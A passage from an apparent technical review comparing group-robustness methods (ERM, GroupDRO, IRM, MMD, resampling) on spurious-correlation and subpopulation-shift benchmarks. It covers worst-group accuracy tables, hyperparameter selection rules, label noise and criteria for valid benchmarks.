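These are worst-group accuracies in percent, with the variation between seeds in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | MMD |
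|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 (4.7) | 78.6 (1.0) | 74.5 (1.5) | 83.9 (1.4) |
| CelebA | 62.6 (1.5) | 89.0 (0.7) | 63.0 (2.5) | 24.4 (2.0) |
| MetaShift | 82.6 (0.4) | 85.6 (0.4) | 83.0 (0.1) | 85.9 (0.7) |
| CheXpert | 50.2 (3.8) | 74.5 (0.2) | 34.4 (1.7) | 50.2 (3.8) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9 (0.3) | 74.4 (0.2) | 67.7 (0.2) | 68.0 (0.6) |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 (0.0) | 19.3 (13.7) | 8.8 (7.2) | 12.8 (10.4) |
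| NICO++ | 37.6 (2.0) | 37.8 (1.8) | 40.0 (0.0) | 40.7 (0.5) |
| ImageNetBG | 81.0 (0.9) | 78.2 (0.3) | 81.3 (0.3) | 80.8 (0.5) |
| Living17 | 8.7 (1.0) | 9.7 (0.7) | 8.7 (1.0) | 8.3 (0.3) |

GroupDRO scored higher than ERM on eight of the nine datasets, and by more than 24 points on CelebA and CheXpert. However, its average accuracy on CelebA was lower, at 91.4% compared with 95.1% for ERM.

IRM was within 2.5 points of ERM on six datasets. It led by 5.4 points on Waterbirds, but ERM's scores there varied by almost as much between seeds. On CheXpert, IRM was 15.8 points worse. The hyperparameter search covered $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000, so too narrow a range is unlikely to explain IRM's results. However, 16 trials sample that range only sparsely.

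Yang and colleagues also report an overall average for each method, but it mixes different measures, such as average accuracy for Living17. A mean over the seven datasets other than Living17 and CXRMultisite is easier to interpret. That mean is 74.0% for GroupDRO, 64.6% for ERM, 63.4% for IRM and 62.0% for MMD. IRM trails ERM only because of CheXpert. Over the other six datasets, IRM averages 68.3% and ERM 67.0%. Plain reweighting, which gives each group a fixed weight based on its size, has the highest seven-dataset mean, at 76.1%.

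GroupDRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. The search varied the learning rate, the batch size and the step size of the group weights, but not the weight penalty or the adjustment for group size. Not varying those two probably explains some of the shortfall, but perhaps not all of it, since a single pass through the data had given 86.0% without either. On CelebA, the two studies' results are almost identical, at 89.0% and 88.9%.

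MMD had the best Waterbirds score in the table and by far the worst CelebA score. Its average and per-class accuracies on CelebA imply that it recognized only about half of the blond faces. This contrast does not follow from the earlier argument about alignment. If the domains were the values of the spurious attribute, matching their features should do more harm on Waterbirds, because the class proportions differ more between domains there. In Waterbirds, 85% of the birds over water and 2% of those over land are waterbirds, while in CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. MMD's CheXpert row is identical to ERM's on all ten measures that Yang and colleagues report, so either the penalty had no effect there or someone copied the row by mistake.

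On MetaShift the methods hardly differ. This version of the dataset has 2,276 training pictures and at least 196 in every group, so pattern-breaking pictures make up at least 17%, well above the shares that Liang and Zou tested. Worst-group accuracy also changes in coarse steps. Several methods each had the same worst-group accuracy in all three of their runs, either 81.5%, 83.1% or 84.6%, and these values are one picture apart if the worst group has 65 test pictures. GroupDRO's 3-point lead over ERM would then amount to two pictures, while the standard error from the choice of test pictures would be nearly 5 points. The variation between seeds does not include this error.

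### GroupDRO without group labels

If nobody has labelled the spurious attribute, the only groups GroupDRO can form are the classes themselves. Its objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_y \hat L_y(\theta),$$

where $\hat L_y$ is the average loss on class $y$. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO can then give waterbirds more weight than landbirds, but it cannot single out the 56 waterbirds on land. They remain 5% of all waterbirds, however much weight the class receives.

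The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent with no attribute labels. The last column is for fixed weights that depend only on class size. IRM and MMD are missing because they need attribute labels for training.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | Reweighting by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.9 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
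| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 25.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Living17 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

GroupDRO and reweighting by class score within 1.5 points of each other on every dataset except NICO++. We would expect this if GroupDRO's gains here come from balancing the classes.

The largest gain, 33 points, is on CheXpert, where the task is to predict whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. Only about 10% of the images have the rarer of the two labels. A classifier that minimizes the average loss gives an image the rare label when that label's probability exceeds 50%. Giving the classes equal weight multiplies the odds of the rare label by nine, so a probability above 10% is enough. The classifier then finds many more of the rare cases, including those in the worst group, but also raises more false alarms. Average accuracy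 fell from 88.6% to 79.2%, and the lower of the two classes' precisions (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) fell from 42.3% to 28.6%. Weighting the classes equally requires no information about CheXpert's attributes, which are race and gender. GroupDRO scored 74.5% with attribute labels, no better than without them.

CheXpert also accounts for most of GroupDRO's average lead over ERM. Over the seven datasets used for the earlier means, GroupDRO averages 67.7% and ERM 61.6%. Without CheXpert, the averages are 66.6% and 64.9%.

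### When balancing the classes strengthens the shortcut

CXRMultisite resembles the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. About 90% of the pneumonia cases come from the Boston data and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford. Only 1.7% of all images and 13.5% of the Boston images show pneumonia, so "healthy" is the best guess for either source without further evidence. The ERM network predicted "healthy" for essentially every image, which gave it an average accuracy of 98.3% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

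Giving the two classes equal weight changes what the source of an image implies. In the reweighted data, 90% of the Boston images show pneumonia and 90% of the Stanford images do not, so the source becomes a very good guide to the label. The GroupDRO network trained without group labels scored almost exactly what a classifier would score by looking at nothing else:

| Measure | Classifier that uses only the source | GroupDRO without group labels |
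|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all images | 90% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy averaged over the two classes | 90% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy averaged over the four groups | 50% | 50.2% |
| Share of "pneumonia" answers that are right | 13.5% | 13.6% |

A classifier can thus score well across classes while depending completely on a spurious attribute. Group labels helped only a little. With them, GroupDRO's accuracy averaged over the four groups rose to 55.9%, and its worst-group accuracy averaged 19.3% but varied widely between seeds.

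### Which types of shift do the methods help with?

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods improve worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, help little with attribute imbalance, and do not help with unseen attributes. To check this for GroupDRO, we list its lead over ERM in percentage points in the table. Many of the datasets combine several types of shift, so each is listed under the type that seems strongest. Two of the datasets, MultiNLI (described earlier) and MIMICNotes, consist of text. The task in MIMICNotes is to predict from hospital notes whether a patient will die.

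| Main type of shift | Dataset | With group labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds | +9.5 | +4.0 |
| | CelebA | +26.4 | +10.7 |
| | MetaShift | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Class imbalance | CheXpert | +24.3 | +33.0 |
| | MIMICNotes | +53.9 | +38.4 |
| Attribute imbalance | MIMIC-CXR | +5.5 | −1.2 |
| | MultiNLI | +9.2 | −2.3 |
| Unseen attributes | ImageNetBG | −2.8 | −0.4 |
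| | NICO++ | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| | Living17 | +1.0 | +0.3 |

Whether GroupDRO helps with attribute imbalance depends on whether it has attribute labels. Without them, it balances the classes, which does not help when an attribute value is equally rare in every class, so it does slightly worse than ERM. With them, it can give the rare attribute value more weight, and it gained 5.5 points on MIMIC-CXR and 9.2 on MultiNLI. Its MultiNLI score of 76.0% is close to the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues draw their main conclusions from the condition without any attribute labels, and they average over methods, many of which do not use them.

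The largest gains in the table are under class imbalance, but they have little to do with spurious correlations, because giving each class a fixed weight produces most of them. For a classifier that depends on the background, the relevant datasets are the three in the first rows. On those datasets, GroupDRO's lead more than doubles with group labels, although choosing the models on the test set may explain part of the increase.

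Under unseen attributes, where there is nothing to reweight, the differences between methods are small, and those for NICO++ are unreliable. NICO++ has 60 kinds of object and six contexts, which make up to 360 groups, and the worst-group score is the lowest score among them. Some of these groups must be tiny, because several methods scored exactly 25.0%, 33.3% or 40.0% in all three runs, and a group with the intended 50 test images cannot produce the first two values. A method's score can therefore depend on one or two images.

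IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed for new environments, did not stand out on unseen attributes either. It beat ERM by 0.3 points on ImageNetBG and 2.4 points on NICO++, and its results on Living17 were identical to ERM's. Neither ImageNetBG nor Living17 has attribute labels that could define domains.

### Shifts that nobody designed

Researchers built the correlation into Waterbirds, MetaShift and CXRMultisite by choosing which images to combine. But in the *WILDS* benchmark described earlier, Koh and colleagues compared ERM, CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO on shifts that arise in practice, such as those between hospitals, regions and groups of people. On the subpopulation shifts, the alternatives had a clear advantage over ERM only on CivilComments, where GroupDRO did best. In this text dataset, a model has to recognize toxic online comments, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions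 a particular identity, such as a religion. None of the three alternatives beat ERM on the satellite images, where the aim is good accuracy in whichever region of the world the model does worst.

Later CivilComments results are consistent for GroupDRO but not for the other methods. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 70.0% for GroupDRO and 55.6% for ERM. In SubpopBench with group labels, GroupDRO scored 70.6%, ERM 63.7%, IRM 63.2% and MMD 54.5%, so neither IRM nor the MMD alignment penalty improved on ERM.

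GroupDRO did not help on the satellite images, possibly because region is a weaker predictor of the label there than background is in Waterbirds. A region can be hard to classify for many reasons, including poor coverage in the training data and buildings that look unlike those elsewhere. Giving a hard region more weight increases its influence on training without removing any shortcut.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

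Papers that introduce new methods usually list GroupDRO and ERM as baselines, but many of the numbers come from earlier papers and so aren't new evidence that GroupDRO works. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.7% for GroupDRO on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, and marks both figures as coming from earlier papers. The GroupDRO results in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* match those of Sagawa and colleagues to the decimal on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, with identical error margins on the first two.

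*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) is more informative because it covers two versions of Waterbirds. In the usual version, 5% of the training images break the correlation between bird type and background, while in the other version none do.

| Method | Worst group, 5% minority | Worst group, no minority | Average, 5% minority | Average, no minority |
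|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 76.2 (6.3) | 57.0 (5.4) | 89.4 | 80.5 |
| GroupDRO | 87.2 (1.3) | 56.5 (1.4) | 93.2 | 79.4 |

GroupDRO's 11-point lead disappeared when the minority images were removed from the training set. Without landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, the two remaining groups are the same as the two classes, so GroupDRO only balances the classes, even though every image has a group label. On the usual version, GroupDRO's 87.2% falls between the SubpopBench figure and the original one, while IRM's 76.2% is close to its 74.5% in SubpopBench.

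The same paper reports IRM's results on six subsets of Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated dog pictures in which breeds are deliberately correlated with distinct backgrounds. IRM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 50.7% to 78.4% and was 9 to 21 points below its average accuracy on every subset.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reruns its baselines under one protocol and chooses every checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. Its own method, SCER, comes first on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and a coloured version of the MNIST digits. The shared protocol removes one source of unfairness, but researchers also tend to know best how to tune their own method. High scores on the standard test sets can also drop when the data change. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, most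 baselines lost noticeable worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority groups changed.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) compares the ERM scores from SubpopBench with those of a stronger ERM network, again without group labels. The GroupDRO column below repeats the SubpopBench scores for reference.

| Dataset | ERM in SubpopBench | GroupDRO in SubpopBench | Stronger ERM |
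|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 77.9 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 66.5 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 86.4 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| Mean | 60.4 | 67.8 | 70.0 |

On CheXpert, better ERM training raised worst-group accuracy by 34 points, slightly more than GroupDRO's whole gain from balancing the classes. On ImageNetBG, better training added almost 10 points, while none of the four methods compared earlier improved on ERM by more than half a point. GroupDRO might gain as much from the same changes, but the paper does not test this. The better-trained ERM remains furthest behind what group labels can achieve on CelebA, where it reaches 66.5% compared with GroupDRO's 89.0%.

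## How much do tuning, labels and choice of benchmark decide the ranking?

The ranking of the five methods depends heavily on how researchers choose hyperparameters, which labels they have when choosing them, and which dataset they test on. On Colored MNIST, for example, IRM ties with ERM under one way of choosing hyperparameters and beats it by almost 12 points under another.

### Three ways to choose hyperparameters

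Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because papers on domain generalization tuned their methods in different ways and often did not explain how. The first version, from July 2020, compares nine methods, including all five discussed here, on seven datasets. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Networks train on three of these styles and are tested on the fourth.

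For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They then repeated the whole study twice more with new random choices, so their error estimates include luck in the search. This took 45,900 networks. They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 candidates:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of the images in each training domain and picks the candidate with the best accuracy on them. It assumes that the test images resemble the training images.
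- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** omits each training domain in turn, measures accuracy on the omitted domain, and retrains the best settings on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the candidate with the best accuracy on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one check per candidate and no early stopping. They do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, because it uses data that a real user would not have.

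The table gives accuracy in percent under each rule, first averaged over all seven datasets and then for Colored MNIST alone.

| Method | All data, training domains | All data, leave one out | All data, test domain | Colored MNIST, training domains | Colored MNIST, leave one out | Colored MNIST, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
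| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |
| CDANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 31.1 | 62.0 |

None of the nine methods beat ERM's overall average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. IRM's small lead under test-domain validation comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it trails ERM by 1.8 points.

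The DomainBed results are little evidence of how the methods perform on minority groups, because GroupDRO there minimizes the loss on the worst domain, and only one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, was designed around a spurious correlation. Under training-domain validation, GroupDRO and IRM trail ERM mostly because of DomainNet, where GroupDRO scored 33.7%, IRM 35.7% and ERM 41.2%.

The ERM networks also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. A method's published lead over ERM may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly trained ERM network.

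Chance can also easily reverse a gap of one point. Kim, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SelfReg*, trained 20 networks for each method and test domain on PACS. RSC, then the state-of-the-art method, averaged 82.1% and ordinary training 81.1%, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.8 points between runs. If the results are independent and normally distributed, a single run of each method would put them in the wrong order about one time in five.

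### Why the rule matters so much on Colored MNIST

A score of 52% on this two-class task is an average over three tests, one on each domain, so it does not necessarily mean the classifier is guessing. Colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains. The digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in all three.

| Colour matches label in test domain | Colour matches label in training domains | Better single feature in training | Its accuracy in the test domain |
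|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% and 80%, average 85% | Colour | 10% |
| 80% | 90% and 10%, average 50% | Shape | 75% |
| 90% | 80% and 10%, average 45% | Shape | 75% |

The three test accuracies average 53%, close to what all five methods scored under training-domain validation. In the first row, a network that ignores colour gets at most 75% of the validation images right, while one that uses colour gets 85%. Training-domain validation therefore rejects the IRM networks that work as intended.

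Leave-one-domain-out validation does even worse. Suppose the test domain is the one with 90% agreement. A network trained only on the 80% domain learns to follow colour and scores about 10% on the 10% domain. A network trained only on the 10% domain learns the opposite rule and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so this validation method favours settings that prevent learning. If it selected such settings in the second and third rows of the table, the average over the three tests would be about 37%, near the observed 34.2% for ERM and 36.3% for IRM.

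With test-domain validation, IRM gains 18.4 points and ERM 6.5. If shape limits accuracy to 75% in the other two tests, IRM must have scored at least 60% in the domain with the reversed correlation to average 70.2%, while ERM may have scored as little as 25% there. Good settings for IRM were therefore among the 20 candidates, but the training domains gave no reason to choose them. Picking one of 20 candidates conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the test domain, which was enough to find good settings for IRM.

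Such tuning assumes that the user has labelled images from the domain where the correlation reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that someone with unrestricted access to these images could simply train on them. They conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

### Stopping training without group labels

Model selection is easier under subpopulation shift because the validation data contain every group, though often without group labels. Yang and colleagues examined several rules for deciding when to stop training. For each rule, they compared the worst-group test accuracy at the stopping point with the best value reached during training.

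On six datasets, two of them text, stopping at the highest average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average. Stopping at the highest *worst-class* accuracy, which needs no attribute labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points. Over all twelve datasets, the drops were 10.2 and 2.4 points. The table lists five of the image datasets, with the share of the rarer label in each.

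| Dataset | Share of rarer label | Loss when stopping by average accuracy | Loss when stopping by worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 10% | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 15% | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| Waterbirds | 23% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 40% | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift | 43% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The loss from using average accuracy grows steadily as one label becomes rarer. Worst-class accuracy corrects for this because it gives the rare label as much influence as the common one. This correction does not help when the classes are equally common and the spurious correlation is equally strong in both.

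In the pet photographs with $p = 5\%$, the background classifier is right for 95% of the cats and 95% of the dogs, while a shape classifier with 85% accuracy in every group scores 85% on both classes. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would therefore favor the background classifier, whose worst-group accuracy is zero. MetaShift is the closest of the five datasets to this case, but it has too many minority images to be a severe test of worst-class selection. Even on CelebA, the average loss was 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 6.3, so some networks lost far more.

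### Two validation images per minority group

Group labels do not help much in selecting a network if the validation set has almost no minority images. In the 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender, the validation sets with two minority groups had 98 images in each majority group and 2 in each minority group. Delzer and Bender selected networks by the average of the four group accuracies, so one minority image counted as much as 49 majority images.

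Suppose one network classifies 40% of a minority group correctly and another 70%. With two validation images from that group and independent errors, the worse network scores higher 12% of the time and ties 31% of the time. A large search makes misleading scores more likely. Among 20 networks that each have a true accuracy of 40% on the group, the chance that at least one classifies both images correctly is 97%.

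In the real results too, the settings chosen on the validation set were not the best ones for the test set. On the ovarian follicle images, where the validation set held more minority images, one correction method reached an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set with the chosen settings. Changing one of them would have given 81.1%. On the blond-hair task with one minority group, the network layer chosen for the correction was not the one that worked best on the test set.

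Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network already trained with ERM, including GroupDRO but not IRM, CORAL or CDANN. Averaged over their nine tests, the uncorrected networks had an average group accuracy of 64.7%. GroupDRO with true group labels raised it to 71.3%, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) raised it to 84.1%. CFKD was the best method in six of the nine tests.

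CFKD alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If it does not, the image joins the training set with its original label, which adds an example that breaks the spurious correlation. To imitate a human expert, Delzer and Bender used a second network as the teacher and trained it on data with equal groups. CFKD needed no group labels, but it had a source of correct answers that GroupDRO lacked. It also avoided the two-image problem, because Delzer and Bender chose its stopping point by how often the teacher agreed with the classifier about the altered images. CFKD's lead comes partly from this extra information.

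### Higher worst-group accuracy with lower precision

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues found that networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's predictions of a given class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across all classes.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays comes from 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. One classifier predicts "sick" only when its confidence is fairly high, and another does so at much lower confidence.

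| | Cautious classifier | Readier classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sick men identified | 30 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Sick women identified | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Healthy men identified | 441 of 450 | 369 of 450 |
| Healthy women identified | 441 of 450 | 369 of 450 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Average accuracy | 93.2% | 82.0% |
| "Sick" answers that are right | 50 of 68 (74%) | 82 of 244 (34%) |

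The readier classifier doubles the worst-group accuracy, but two thirds of its "sick" answers are false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of patients are sick, and the classifier answers "sick" for a fraction $r$ of the sick and $f$ of the healthy, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When 10% of images are positive ($\pi = 10\%$), a one-point rise in the false-positive rate $f$ adds nine times as many false positives as a one-point rise in recall $r$ adds true positives. Group accuracy doesn't reflect this imbalance because it is calculated within each group, regardless of the group's size. On CheXpert, where one label is rare, GroupDRO's large gain came with a fall in precision from added false positives.

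Worst-group accuracy and precision trade off when a classifier gives the rare label more often without getting better at telling the classes apart. Better features can improve both, so Yang and colleagues go too far in calling the trade-off fundamental. On a balanced test set of pet photographs, replacing the background classifier with the 85% shape classifier raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 85% and precision from 50% to 85%. Whether precision falls also depends on the mix of images in the test set, since the same replacement lowers precision from 90% to 85% on photographs with the training mix at $p = 10\%$.

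### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used the published SubpopBench scores to compare method rankings across datasets. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods. Those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. NICO++ is a weak example because its tiny groups make the scores erratic and its main difficulty is unseen attributes. The weak agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA is more troubling because both are standard tests of spurious correlation.

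They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others, or there is nothing to correct. Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies, or the benchmark cannot rank them. Finally, a benchmark should agree most with others in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty. To measure that difficulty, they train one network by ERM and another with each group weighted by the inverse of its size, and compare the probabilities the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

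$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, \text{ERM network})}.$$

A large $K$ means that reweighting helps the worst group a lot, which suggests that the spurious correlation was the main problem. A value near zero means that the group is hard for other reasons, or not hard at all. The table's two middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference between their $K$ values grows, so higher is better.

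| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

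ImageNetBG fails all three criteria. CelebA has a higher $K$ than Waterbirds even though its normalized mutual information is much lower. Mutual information depends only on the labels, while $K$ also depends on how easily a network can learn each feature. $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

The first two criteria are persuasive, but the third has weaker support. Each agreement score comes from a line fitted through only a few benchmarks. Waterbirds shares the top score with Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. Two such similar datasets are bound to agree. The division between valid and invalid benchmarks is also partly a matter of judgement. MetaShift passes, although the standard deviation across methods is only 3.0 points, less than the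 sampling error we would expect from its small test groups.

Bell and colleagues found that eight different methods came first at least once across eleven benchmarks. GroupDRO came first on three, and IRM on none. GroupDRO and simply balancing the groups were among the few methods that did well consistently.

For a new dataset, they recommend computing $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that did best on it. They tested this rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. In six cases the rule chose a better method than GroupDRO, which had the best average over all the benchmarks, but the mean gain was only 0.35 points. Always resampling the groups to equal size, which had the best average over the valid benchmarks, would have beaten the rule by 0.5 points. That result depends on MetaShift, where the rule's choice scored 72.3% and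 resampling scored 80.0%. The evidence does not yet show that matching benchmarks is worth the effort.

### When labels are noisy

Wrong labels in the training data should, in theory, favour IRM and GroupDRO over ERM. *Understanding Domain Generalization* explains this by counting the examples a large network has to memorize. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of labels that are wrong. A classifier that uses a perfect core feature must memorize every wrong label. One that uses the background must memorize each photograph whose recorded label disagrees with the background. For 1,000 pet photographs with $p = 5\%$, the expected numbers are:

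| Wrong labels | Exceptions to the shape rule | Exceptions to the background rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 25% | 250 | 275 | 25 |

Noise adds exceptions to both rules but narrows the difference, because a minority photograph with a wrong label fits the background rule. In general, the difference is $np(1-2\eta)$ for $n$ examples. The paper proves for linear models with many noise inputs that the background solution has smaller weights, with high probability, if

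$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n\,p\,(1-2\eta)\,C .$$

The left-hand side is the extra weight needed to use the core feature instead of the spurious one, and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorize an example. Because training favours small weights, more noise or a smaller minority share makes the model more likely to depend on the background, while more data makes this less likely.

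IRM's penalty resists this memorization. Take one example with label 1 and score $\phi$, and let $\sigma$ be the probability the network gives to that label. If we apply the IRMv1 penalty to this example alone, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$1 + 2\lambda\phi\,(1-\sigma)(\phi\sigma - 1).$$

At $\phi = 0.5$, where the network gives the label a probability of 62%, this factor is about $1 - 0.26\lambda$. With $\lambda = 100$, it is $-25$, so a training step makes the network less confident in the label. The penalty stops opposing the loss once the score passes about 1.28, a probability of 78%, so it is a barrier to memorization that a network could still cross. In practice, IRMv1 averages the gradient over a domain before squaring it, which can weaken the effect on any single example. GroupDRO has no such barrier, but its focus on the worst group slows memorization early in training.

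Experiments on Colored MNIST are consistent with this account. With almost no label noise, ERM did about as well as IRM and GroupDRO. As noise increased, IRM and GroupDRO both did better than ERM, with GroupDRO slightly behind IRM. At 25% noise, the level in the original Colored MNIST, GroupDRO memorized the wrong labels, as ERM did, when training ran for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. IRM mostly avoided this.

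The advantage did not carry over to photographs. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for pretrained ResNet-50 networks with clean training labels and with 10% of the labels changed. In Waterbirds and CelebA, each of the four groups served as a domain. Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ have two domains, and the second has twice as many minority images as the first.

| Dataset | ERM, clean | IRM, clean | GroupDRO, clean | ERM, 10% noise | IRM, 10% noise | GroupDRO, 10% noise |
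|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 61.9 |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 64.6 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| CelebA | 88.1 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 61.7 |

With noisy labels, IRM scored below ERM on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 3.8 points. GroupDRO was within about one point of ERM on three of them and 3.7 points behind on CelebA+. The results fit the theory better for V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalizes differences in loss between domains. With noise, V-REx had the highest score on Waterbirds+ (66.6%) and CelebA+ (69.9%), but it trailed ERM on the other two.

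The paper suggests several reasons for IRM's failure. Pretrained networks need few training steps, which leaves less time to memorize wrong labels. In CelebA, the spurious feature, gender, may be harder to learn than hair colour. The domains may also be too similar. In Waterbirds+, minority images make up about 3.4% of one domain and 6.6% of the other, compared with 10% and 20% in Colored MNIST.

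Scores in the clean columns also depend heavily on the domain labels. On CelebA, ERM scored 88.1% when the domains were the four groups but 71.7% when they were two mixtures of groups. DomainBed draws equal batches from each domain, so even ERM trained on balanced groups when the four groups were the domains. This 16-point difference is several times larger than any gap between the three methods in the table.

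## Are balancing and last-layer retraining enough?

Balancing and last-layer retraining are enough on most image benchmarks, provided that part of the data has group labels and the smallest group has more than a handful of images. Balancing the groups during training roughly matches GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, as does ordinary training (ERM) followed by retraining the last layer on a small balanced set.

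### Three ways to balance the groups

Of the 1,000 pet photographs, 450 are in each majority group and 50 are in each minority group. *Subsampling* keeps 50 photographs from each group and discards the other 800. *Resampling* keeps all 1,000 but draws equally often from every group, so a given outdoor cat appears nine times as often as a given indoor cat. *Reweighting* uses every photograph once per pass and multiplies the loss on minority photographs by nine. Resampling and reweighting have the same effect on average, and many papers use one name for both.

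In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared subsampling and resampling with GroupDRO. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, trained each combination five times, and chose the best combination by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations between runs in brackets. CivilComments and MultiNLI are the text datasets described earlier.

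| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 (1.0) | 79.7 (3.7) | 61.3 (2.0) | 67.6 (1.2) |
| Group resampling | 87.6 (1.6) | 84.3 (1.8) | 72.0 (1.9) | 69.6 (1.0) |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 (1.1) | 85.6 (2.3) | 71.8 (1.4) | 68.9 (0.8) |
| GroupDRO | 87.1 (3.4) | 86.9 (1.1) | 69.9 (1.2) | 78.0 (0.7) |

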